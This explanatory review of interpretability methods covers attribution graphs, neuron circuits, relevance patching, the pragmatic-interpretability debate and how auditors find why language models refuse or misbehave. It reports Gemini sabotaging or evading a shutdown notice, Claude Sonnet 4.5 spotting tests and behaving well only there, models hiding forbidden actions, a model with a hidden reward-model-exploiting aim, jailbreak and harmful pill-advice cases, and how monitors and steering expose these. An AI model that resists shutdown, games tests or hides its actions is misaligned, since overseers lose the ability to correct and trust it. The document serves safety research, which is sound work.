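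Frozen attention causes many of the failures. When asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945, and the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt. The graph did not show why the model attended to B instead of A or C, which was the interesting part of the computation. Freezing attention can also make experiments misleading. In the jailbreak, suppressing features for the start of a sentence made the model refuse directly when its attention weights were held fixed, but the model continued to comply when the weights could change.

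Error nodes can hide the mechanism entirely. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a garbled request for malware and found that nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was unusual. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since attackers often write unusual prompts on purpose.

The graphs also show only active features, but a harmful answer may depend on a refusal feature that stayed inactive. One concept may be split among many features. Haiku completed 12 prompts with "during", but no feature was active on all 12. An auditor who recognises a mechanism in one graph may therefore miss it in the next.

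Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety audits. They would treat a failure to find problems in a model as only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily miss them.

### Explaining where attention goes

Anthropic returned to the attention problem in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the same activations they receive. Suppose that the residual stream at position $i$ is a sum of feature vectors $v_s$ with activations $a_s$, and that position $j$ has activations $b_t$. The raw attention score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

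$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_s \sum_t a_s\, b_t\, (v_s W_Q) \cdot (v_t W_K)$$

The full version includes constant and error terms. The team also records how much each attention head contributed to each edge in the graph, so an auditor can look up the heads behind an edge and the feature pairs that directed their attention.

In the history question, the relevant heads attended to option B because "correct answer" features were active on its text. Suppressing these features on B and adding them to another option shifted the model's choice. The team could not fully explain how the model identified the correct date, because error nodes obscured the earlier steps.

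Another, less expected example came from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and another did so when it clashed. Haiku did not seem to recall the fruit's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to judge whether 18 + 5 = 23.

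These results fill part of the gap, but the method has limitations. Attention weights depend on competition among all positions, and the method doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the alternatives. One feature's influence on another through an MLP is also nonlinear, whereas it was linear with transcoders. In one name-copying experiment, the team had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads, which they suspect was because other heads compensated, much like the backup heads in GPT-2.

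### Open tools and tracing in neurons

Outside researchers could not inspect Claude's activations, but Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that makes the same kind of graph for open models. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the software, which traces a circuit from a single prompt in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open tools stopped at 2 billion. Users can test their interpretations by setting features to new values, and people who don't write code can use the software through the website Neuronpedia. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have collaborated on replicating and extending the work.

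The library still needs transcoders already trained for the model. Longer prompts also activate more features, which slows the calculation and can make the graph too large to handle. The library is therefore poorly suited to long documents, where input attribution is most useful.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ask whether researchers need the second network. They argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by using the entries of an MLP's output vector instead of the neurons inside it. On Llama 3.1 8B, using the neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also scored neurons with relevance patching (RelP), a version of attribution patching that uses the modified gradient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Comparing each activation with zero removes the need for a second, contrasting prompt.

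The main test used sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". Arora and colleagues kept the activations of the chosen neurons and replaced all the others with averages. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the logit difference, and replacing only those neurons removed nearly all of it. The neurons performed as well as features from sparse autoencoders, which have error terms and must first be trained. But agreement is a simple behaviour, and the result doesn't show that a few hundred neurons would explain a refusal.

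They then repeated the Dallas example on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The trace returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron associated with state capitals could make the model name the state instead of its capital. These effects are good evidence that the chosen neurons matter. The match with Haiku's groups is weaker evidence, because the researchers selected and sorted the neurons with the earlier result in mind. RelP also freezes attention weights, so tracing neurons this way does not explain where attention goes.

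### Describing graphs automatically

A graph of 257 neurons still takes a person a long time to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated that work in *ADAG*. For each neuron, their system computes gradient times input, with the neuron's activation as the target, to show which prompt tokens activated it. It also computes how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. The system groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models describe each group, so input attribution helps label the parts of a circuit.

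ADAG scores a description by having a language model use it to predict the group's token scores, then correlating the predictions with the real scores. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, descriptions of what activated each group had an average correlation of 0.77 when written by a language model and 0.78 when written by a human expert. For descriptions of each group's effects on the output, the language model averaged 0.81 and the expert 0.65. ADAG then processed the whole set of capital-city questions without human labels. Switching off a group it had labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%.

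The safety test used a prompt in which an impatient user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes recommended taking them all. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for more than 150 variants of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and changed one group at a time while the model answered the original prompt 50 times. Without intervention, 28% of replies were harmful. Switching off a group that responded to "pills", which ADAG had labelled as a safety redirect, raised the figure to 88%. Doubling a group that responded to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%, and switching that group off lowered it to 12%. Some interventions also increased the share of incoherent replies, from 5% to as much as 21%.

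Other labels were misleading. Switching off a group called "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the share of harmful advice to 56%. An auditor who had read only the labels would have predicted the opposite in both cases.

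## The case for trying behavioural tests first

In the pill experiment, Arora and colleagues found out what each group of neurons did by switching it off and counting harmful replies. An auditor could also count replies without changing any neurons. For example, she could take "ridiculous" out of the user's message, collect another 50 replies and count how many still recommend all five pills. Some researchers think she should start with tests like this, and use token scores or circuits only if the tests don't answer her question.

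Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, argues at length for trying behavioural tests first. Its writers included Nanda, Conmy and Kramár, who had all worked on attribution patching. Their team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, which means explaining in full what a network computes and how. They now think that goal is far out of reach and that most researchers who want to make AI safer should work on something else.

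### Simple methods and real tasks

The team starts from a safety problem, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and looks for a task on today's models that tracks progress on it. One such task is to find a model organism's hidden goal without being told it. AuditBench turns this task into a benchmark. The team then tries the methods that take the least effort. These include prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, and two simple white-box methods, steering vectors and probes trained on activations. More complicated tools are worth using only if they beat these. An attribution graph can count as a low-effort method if someone has already trained the transcoders.

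This advice came partly from a disappointment. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and for months measured progress by how accurately the features reconstructed a model's activations. The reconstructions improved, but nobody could say what a given error meant for an auditor. The team learned more from trying actual tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few learned features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than steering vectors and probes when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

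The team also stopped believing that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous. Patching can give misleading results when other components compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads did. Many of the behaviours that now worry auditors also involve large models, tools and long written reasoning, where most existing techniques work poorly. Test tasks can mislead too, since a lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

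### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

The team's main example began with a report by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. One worry was that the models valued their own survival. They might instead have put the maths first because nobody had told them which instruction took priority, or they might have treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle.

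Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to distinguish between these explanations in a modified version of Palisade's environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked at a command line, where the user told it to request problems one at a time with `./next_task` and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down, so the model would lose the chance to submit its answers if it followed the instruction to request another problem.

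Across 1,000 runs, Gemini made the request on its next turn only 7% of the time. In the other 93%, it tried to submit early, save its results or read the shutdown script, among other things. The team counted all of these as non-compliance, so the 93% is not a sabotage rate. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

Next the team warned Gemini in advance that a shutdown notice might come and that it must comply. Compliance rose to 84%, although in some of the remaining runs the model tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it. The researchers then read the reasoning that Gemini wrote just after the notice. Whenever it failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its task or at least avoid losing its work. That suggested a conflict between instructions, which the team tested with further changes:

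| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Statement that allowing shutdown overrides all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

A strong survival drive should have appeared when Gemini learned that it would be wiped, and also when the maths was finished and only the shutdown remained. It appeared in neither case. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

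Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may have come from the new prompt's additional instruction to keep requesting problems. The team added it because Gemini sometimes issued no command, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Also, 1,000 runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

Other prompts did not work as well. Palisade's *shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced the resistance of OpenAI's reasoning models but did not end it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they were less effective than Google DeepMind's prompts. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a larger study with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the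 system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

Google DeepMind concluded that the environment is too confounded to provide good evidence of self-preservation, and that it is better evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions. The study does not rule out a mild preference to survive. *A Pragmatic Vision* calls Gemini "simply confused", which is a somewhat stronger claim than the experiments support.

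Some readers thought the study had missed the point. One commenter argued that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so a model that resists to finish its maths is already reasoning in the way that safety researchers fear. An explicit instruction can override that reasoning in one situation, but nobody can write one for every situation. One of the researchers replied that a goal set by a prompt is much easier to control than a goal the model keeps across contexts, and that the study gave no evidence of the latter. The study's prompt changes can't show which view is right, because under either one a model would comply once the priority is clear. Another commenter proposed a more informative test, in which the shutdown would conflict with a drive instilled by fine-tuning.

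### What an edit adds to a score

Each version of the shutdown test is a causal experiment on the input. If $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ the edited one, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = P(\text{comply} \mid x') - P(\text{comply} \mid x)$$

For the advance warning, the difference is 0.84 - 0.07 = 0.77. The researchers chose the wording and kept the rest of the environment the same, so the edit caused the difference, apart from sampling error. They still don't know which words in the edit caused it, or what happened inside the model.

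A gradient score, by contrast, covers only the tokens of one fixed prompt. The sentence that mattered most in the shutdown test was missing from the original prompt, so no method could have scored it there. Scores for that prompt might correctly highlight the shutdown notice and the order to submit answers. An auditor would then know that both mattered, but she would still have to guess that a rule about which takes priority would resolve the conflict, and then try it.

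Deletion also edits the prompt, so it is closer to a behavioural test. But a deletion program removes tokens one by one without testing a hypothesis, while the Gemini team chose changes that would produce different results under the rival explanations. The team also counted actions over many runs. This matters because Gemini reasoned and acted differently from run to run, and an attribution score for one reply would have explained only that reply.

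Edits have a weakness that more runs can't fix, which is that the model may recognise the test, as in UK AISI's audit. Gemini had wondered whether the notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of its non-compliant runs under the original instructions, and in 89% of those after the advance warning.

### Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from suspecting a test

Anthropic ran into this problem when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Google DeepMind recounts that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

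Realistic test scenarios are hard to write, and the model can detect text written by another language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing them. Instead of rewriting the tests, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector, the same kind of tool that Cheng and colleagues studied for refusal. They built the vector from a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user.

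Sonnet misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases with the vector subtracted. Vectors from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on the technique. Subtracting the vector did not require knowing how Sonnet recognised a test, and Nanda concludes that access to a model's internals can help an audit even without a detailed understanding of them.

Google DeepMind points out that the vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour as well as testing, so subtracting it could cause the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts that this happened with Sonnet. But several other vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone in the scenarios, so the result depends on which vector the researchers use. The 8% is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but much weaker evidence of how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use.

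### Anthropic changes its priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction in a similar way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, as in the work on Haiku's circuits. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

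The reasons differ somewhat from Google DeepMind's, though. The Gemini investigation relied on reading the model's reasoning, and Lindsey expects that method to get worse as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, and the transcript may not show it. An auditor who accepts this argument would still start with simple methods, but she would use white-box ones sooner.

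The most promising of the newer methods turn activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation $h$ in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the gap between $h$ and

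$$\hat{h} = \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))$$

where AV is the copy that writes and AR the copy that rebuilds. A description that leaves out important information should make the activation harder to rebuild. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test and did not say so. The team backed up its case studies with other methods, including changes to the prompt. On an auditing benchmark, AI agents equipped with the tool did better than those without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

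However, the training does not directly reward a description for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the texts plausible interpretations, and a fluent sentence about what a model believes is the kind of explanation Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. Lindsey is also cautious. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools of this sort, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

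Some simpler tools read out single concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which applies one linear map per layer to show which concepts the model represents there. The lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Its backward passes use layer-wise relevance propagation, so rules that researchers devised to score input tokens now help them read a model's middle layers.

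### The reply from those who want full reverse-engineering

Many researchers have not followed the two companies. An online review of AI safety research puts the number still working on reverse engineering at the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff (*Reverse engineering*). Their original hope was to read a transformer as a programmer reads source code recovered from a finished program (Elhage et al., 2021, quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). This might reveal problems that nobody has yet observed, including in future models, whereas behavioural tests cover only the situations someone thinks to try.

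A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision* raised another objection, doubting that anyone can plan important discoveries by working backwards from their uses. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only projects likely to prove useful within ten years. The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected work may produce the largest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it. But the team thinks the next person to join the field will usually do more good on a concrete task, because many researchers already prefer undirected work.

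The most direct challenge comes from Cammarata, who disputes the claim that full understanding is out of reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He helped to found the study of circuits in image models. A famous neuron in that work responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as evidence of superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both.

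Cammarata blames flaws in the old network's design for much of the apparent muddle. When he added ordinary improvements and kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He also thinks many neurons with several functions started with one and extended it to related ones. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% had one main function, roughly 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

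If this holds up, researchers could study a network directly, without a second network that has its own errors. *Media Monitor* also reports the views of two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a person may know what each neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them together produce a decision. Google DeepMind would judge reverse-engineering, like any other method, by its results on tasks, and the share of neurons with a clear description is not yet such a result.

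## Whether token scores and circuits differ in kind

The fastest methods for scoring the words in a prompt and for scoring a model's components use the same calculation, although people arguing over reverse-engineering assume that the two are different activities. Both methods take a list of numbers inside the model, subtract a reference value, and multiply the result by a gradient. It is less clear that auditors can use the two kinds of score to answer the same questions, which matters when they decide how far into the model to look.

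### One formula at any depth

Write $a$ for an activation anywhere in the model, $b$ for a baseline value and $m$ for the logit difference. The score is

$$S = (a - b)\cdot\nabla_a m$$

Attribution patching is this product with its sign reversed, since patching puts $b$ in place of $a$. Gradient times input is the special case where $a$ is a token's embedding and $b$ is zero. The same product scores a single neuron. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* calls attribution patching on edges "essentially identical" to gradient times input with a baseline. Nanda made a similar connection for attention, where multiplying an attention weight by its gradient estimates the effect of setting that weight to zero.

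Suppose two tokens with strengths $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ feed a neuron $n = 3x_1 - x_2$, and the output is $m = 0.4n$. The neuron's activation is 5, so its score against a baseline of zero is 5 × 0.4 = 2, which is the whole output. The token scores are 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 and 1 × (-0.4) = -0.4, which also add up to 2. Both calculations divide the same number, one at the neuron and one at the prompt. In a real transformer, the totals differ between layers because many steps are not linear, and layer-wise relevance propagation is designed to keep them equal.

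Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the resemblance goes well beyond gradients. They compare methods for scoring input features, training examples and model components, and conclude that the three differ mainly in perspective. Most ways of scoring tokens have a counterpart inside the model:

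| What the method does | On tokens | On components |
|---|---|---|
| Removes or replaces one part and reruns the model | Deletion | Activation patching |
| Averages the effect over many subsets | Shapley values | Neuron Shapley |
| Multiplies a difference by a gradient | Gradient times input | Attribution patching |
| Averages gradients along a path | Integrated gradients | EAP-IG |
| Fits a linear model to many removals | LIME | COAR |

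The failures carry over too, including the zero scores that gradients can give to redundant causes. Zhang and colleagues also look for methods that are common in one area but rare in another. For example, researchers already used second-order gradients to measure how two input features act together, but had hardly tried them on components.

### A token-scoring rule inside the circuit

Relevance patching (RelP) puts this overlap to practical use. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the activation difference from attribution patching but replace the gradient with $\rho_a$, the coefficient that layer-wise relevance propagation assigns at that point in the model:

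$$\Delta_a^{\mathrm{RelP}} = (a' - a)\cdot\rho_a$$

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the method to study many circuits and likewise describes it as the same product with a different second factor.

The coefficient comes from an ordinary backward pass that holds some quantities constant. One is the divisor in the rescaling step. Another is $\Phi(z)$ in the function $g(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, which many MLPs use, where $\Phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At $z = -0.75$, the neuron's output is about -0.17, but the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.001. Attribution patching would therefore estimate that moving $z$ to zero changes almost nothing. RelP uses $\Phi(-0.75)$, about 0.227, as the slope and estimates a change of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17, which matches the actual change. RelP's estimate is exact for a move to zero but approximate for other patches.

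Some newer models also multiply two signals inside the MLP. Gradient times input credits each signal with the whole product, which counts it twice. RelP halves the credit, so each signal gets 3 from a product of 6.

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on GPT-2's name task and seven other models, using 100 pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. They carried out the real patches on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, then correlated the results with each estimate. Rounded to two decimal places, the correlations for four of the models were as follows, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

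| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP matched the real patches more closely than attribution patching did in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and the two nearly tied on the other, attention outputs in GPT-2 small. For the MLPs of GPT-2 large, attribution patching was no better than guessing. However, RelP's correlations with the real patches were only 0.55 to 0.62 in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models and the closest to what an auditor would examine. An auditor would still need to run real patches on the leading candidates.

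RelP also did about as well as integrated gradients at finding circuits of learned features for verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model, using one backward pass instead of ten steps. On Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that RelP beat integrated gradients for nearly every type of component, though not for learned features of the residual stream. They also froze the attention weights, a rule that Jafari and colleagues list but did not use in their own tests. Unlike attribution patching, RelP requires someone to choose such rules for each model design.

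### Learning the scores

Matryoshka attribution, from September 2026, starts at the shared formula and then moves away from it. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a score $s_c$ for each component by gradient descent. At every training step they draw a random budget $k$ and give each component a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_c = \sigma(s_c + t_k), \qquad \sum_c \alpha_c = k$$

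The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $t_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$. A component with a weight of 0.8 keeps 80% of its own activation and takes the other 20% from a contrasting prompt. Training raises the scores of the components that matter most for preserving the model's original answer. Because $k$ varies, training produces a single ranking in which each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones.

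All the scores start at zero, so at first every component has the same weight $\alpha$. With plain gradient descent, the first update to each score is proportional to

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(G_c - \bar{G})$$

where $G_c$ is the component's gradient-times-input effect on the answer and $\bar{G}$ is the average over all components. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and three components have effects of 3, 1 and -1, their scores move in proportion to 0.5, 0 and -0.5. Stopping here would give a ranking by gradient times input, and averaging this step over all budgets gives a form of integrated gradients. Later steps measure each effect while many other components are partly replaced, so the scores can reflect how components work in combination.

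The method leads the public ranking for the circuit-finding task in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score averages the share of the model's logit difference that circuits of various sizes preserve, so it can exceed 1 only if some circuits give the right answer a larger lead than the full model does. Leaving out components that reduce this lead therefore raises the score, so a score nearly three times as high doesn't mean the circuits are three times as faithful. Arora and colleagues recognise the problem and add a measure based on whether small circuits still give the right answer the higher logit. On that measure, the standard version was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

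### Putting the tokens back into the circuit

Many automatic methods for finding circuits ignore differences between token positions. They add up each connection's scores over all positions in the prompt and keep the connections with the largest totals. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out that a connection with a score of 100 at one position and -100 at another has a total of zero, so these methods discard it. A connection with a small effect at every position can also outrank one with a large effect at only one.

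They measured the damage from this cancellation by ranking connections on GPT-2 small's name task with and without it. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method was used on different samples of the data. To fix this, they score each connection separately at each position and add connections that run between positions through attention. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

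Prompts of different lengths are harder to compare because the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues had a language model divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year, so that they could compare the spans across prompts. The circuits improved when they told the language model which tokens had high gradient-times-input scores. In the war example, with this information, it separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as a human expert had done, instead of grouping all four. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human divisions.

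Barez and colleagues doubt token scores, but they accept that attribution begins to overlap with mechanistic methods when researchers apply it to internal representations. So the formula alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of explanation. Anyone arguing that they differ in kind has to show that researchers can learn something from a component's score that they can't learn from a token's.

### Two models with the same token scores

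Suppose that $x$ is the strength of a cue that signals harm and also often appears in safety tests, such as a stock request for malware. Let $z$ be the strength of a subtler sign of harm that tests rarely include. Two models both compute

$$h = x + z, \qquad e = x$$

where $h$ represents harm and $e$ represents how much the prompt looks like a test. Model A uses $h$ as its refusal score, and model B uses $e$. An auditor gives both of them a typical test prompt, with $x = 1$ and $z = 0$:

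| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal score on the test prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Token scores for $x$ and $z$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Refusal score after setting $h$ to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal score after setting $e$ to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal score on a prompt with $x = 0$, $z = 1$ | 1 | 0 |

Gradient times input, deletion and integrated gradients from zero all give $x$ the whole credit in both models, and they are correct, because the cue caused both refusals. But model A refuses because the request is harmful, while model B refuses because the request looks like a test, and B will comply with a harmful request that doesn't look like a test. The slope for $z$ is 1 in A and 0 in B, but $z$ has a strength of zero here, so gradient times input gives it a score of zero in both models. In a real prompt, an absent word has no position to score.

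The auditor can tell the models apart by applying the shared formula one step further in, at $h$, where it gives 1 in model A and 0 in model B. The calculation hasn't changed, so the difference comes from where she takes the score.

She needs more than the test prompt, though, because $h$ and $e$ are both 1 on it and she can't tell which of them represents harm. She has to see how each responds to other prompts before she can interpret "the model relies on $h$". She could also skip the internals and try a prompt with $x = 0$ and $z = 1$, which would expose model B immediately, but only if she thinks of $z$. Zhang and colleagues emphasize unity but accept a similar point about bias, that token scores may show no reliance on sensitive features even when the model's neurons encode biased patterns.

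### Opposing paths and constant dispositions

A token's score is also a total over every path from that token to the output. For example, the word "exploit" might add 3 to a refusal score through components that detect harm and subtract 2 through components that detect a security professional at work, giving a token score of +1. In another model, the same word might get the same score through a single path that adds 1.

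The token scores are the same, but the models would respond very differently to a change. If further training weakened the harm path in the first model, the word's effect could fall from +1 to -2, so that it made refusal less likely. An attacker could get the same result by finding text that interferes with that path. An auditor who saw only +1 would think the word had a minor influence, when it has two strong, opposing effects that nearly cancel. Haklay and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation inside circuits, so looking at components helps the auditor only if she avoids adding up their effects too early.

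Some causes of behaviour don't vary with the prompt. Let the refusal score be $f(x) = x + c$, where $x$ is a token's input value and $c$ is a constant learned in training. With $x = 1$ and $c = 2$, the score is 3. Gradient times input attributes 1 to the token, as do integrated gradients, which explain only the difference $f(1) - f(0) = 3 - 2$. Neither method attributes the remaining 2 to any token. A model with $c = 0$ would have the same token scores but a much weaker tendency to refuse.

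Patching can also miss the constant. If $c$ has the same value on the clean and corrupted prompts, then $a' - a$ is zero and so is the score. Comparing a component's activation with zero instead would reveal the constant, as long as some component carries it. The model trained to exploit reward models is a realistic case, since the feature for its hidden aim was active in chats on any subject. Token scores might have highlighted the formatting markers, but those appear in every chat and don't reveal the aim.

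Another option is to compare the model with an earlier version of itself. Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared two Llama chat models with their versions before chat training. They applied their learned scores to the weights and traced refusal to changes in 1–2% of them. A disposition like refusal affects the response to many prompts without corresponding to any word in them.

### Splitting a token's credit by route

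A method from May 2026 recovers some of this detail without giving up token scores. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace the credit for an output backwards from component to component until it reaches the prompt. The score of token $i$ is then a sum over the paths that start there,

$$T_i = \sum_{p\ \text{from}\ i} C_p$$

and the method lists each path with its sign. In the "exploit" example, the auditor would see +3 and -2 as well as the total.

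The method runs the model once and uses no gradients. It first measures how much each component adds directly to the logit. It divides a head's credit among the tokens the head attended to, according to how far each token's value vector pushed towards the output. It then passes each share back to the earlier components that shaped the head's query, key or value. An MLP's credit goes to its active neurons, and from there to whatever activated them. In the main version, the query, key and value routes each have a fixed weight of one third. These weights are a convention, much like rollout's equal weight for the residual connection, and do not measure how much each route matters.

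Chen and colleagues tested it on 100 sentences from GPT-2 small's name task. The correct name got the most credit in 97% of them, but this is weak evidence, because the model copies that name from the prompt and almost any tracing method would find it. So they traced the wrong name instead. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one might expect both mentions of "John" to promote "John" as the answer. The first mention received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%.

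They then ran matched sentences with three different names, so GPT-2 had no repetition to detect. A name in the same place as the second "John" received 23.9% of the credit for promoting itself and 8.7% for promoting an unrelated name. Repetition therefore cut the second "John"'s credit to about the level of an unrelated word, while the first kept nearly all of its credit. This fits the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by patching, in which the repeated name triggers a signal to avoid it. When Chen and colleagues traced only the keys, the gap between the two mentions shrank from 14.9 points to 7.3, which suggests that much of the suppression shows up only through the queries and values.

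The method can also start from heads in the middle of the model, such as the name movers. It always found the S-inhibition heads among the inputs to the name movers' queries, usually ranked first. Two other connections from the known circuit appeared in at least 95% of cases. But the researchers knew which heads to start from and whether to look at queries, keys or values, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar behaviour would not. Without that knowledge to filter the results, the ranking tends to favour MLPs and early heads because so many paths run through them.

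In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the first mention again received more credit than the second, by 25 to 81 points. In three of them, the second mention counted against the repeated name. All these results come from one task with short prompts, and the method only divides up a computation that has already happened. Chen and colleagues accept that it can't show what the model would do if something changed, so patching is still needed for that.

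### Which of the auditor's questions each level can answer

If the auditor wants to know which words triggered a refusal, token scores are the right level of explanation. With a list of influential attention heads, she would still have to work out what in the prompt had activated them. The internal differences between models A and B don't matter for this purpose, because the same word triggered both refusals and editing it would change both.

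To learn how a word in the prompt led to a refusal, a researcher needs to examine the model's components or the routes through it. Dividing the attribution by route can show that two strong effects nearly cancel, and can identify the attention heads involved. She has to intervene on those heads to establish that the model depends on them, and compare their behavior across prompts to establish what they represent.

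Predicting how the model will respond to other requests requires both levels of analysis. In the two-model example, finding that A relies on $h$ lets her predict a refusal when $z$ appears alone only if she also knows that $z$ activates $h$, which is a fact about inputs. Token scores can suggest which inputs to vary, and she can track a component as she varies them.

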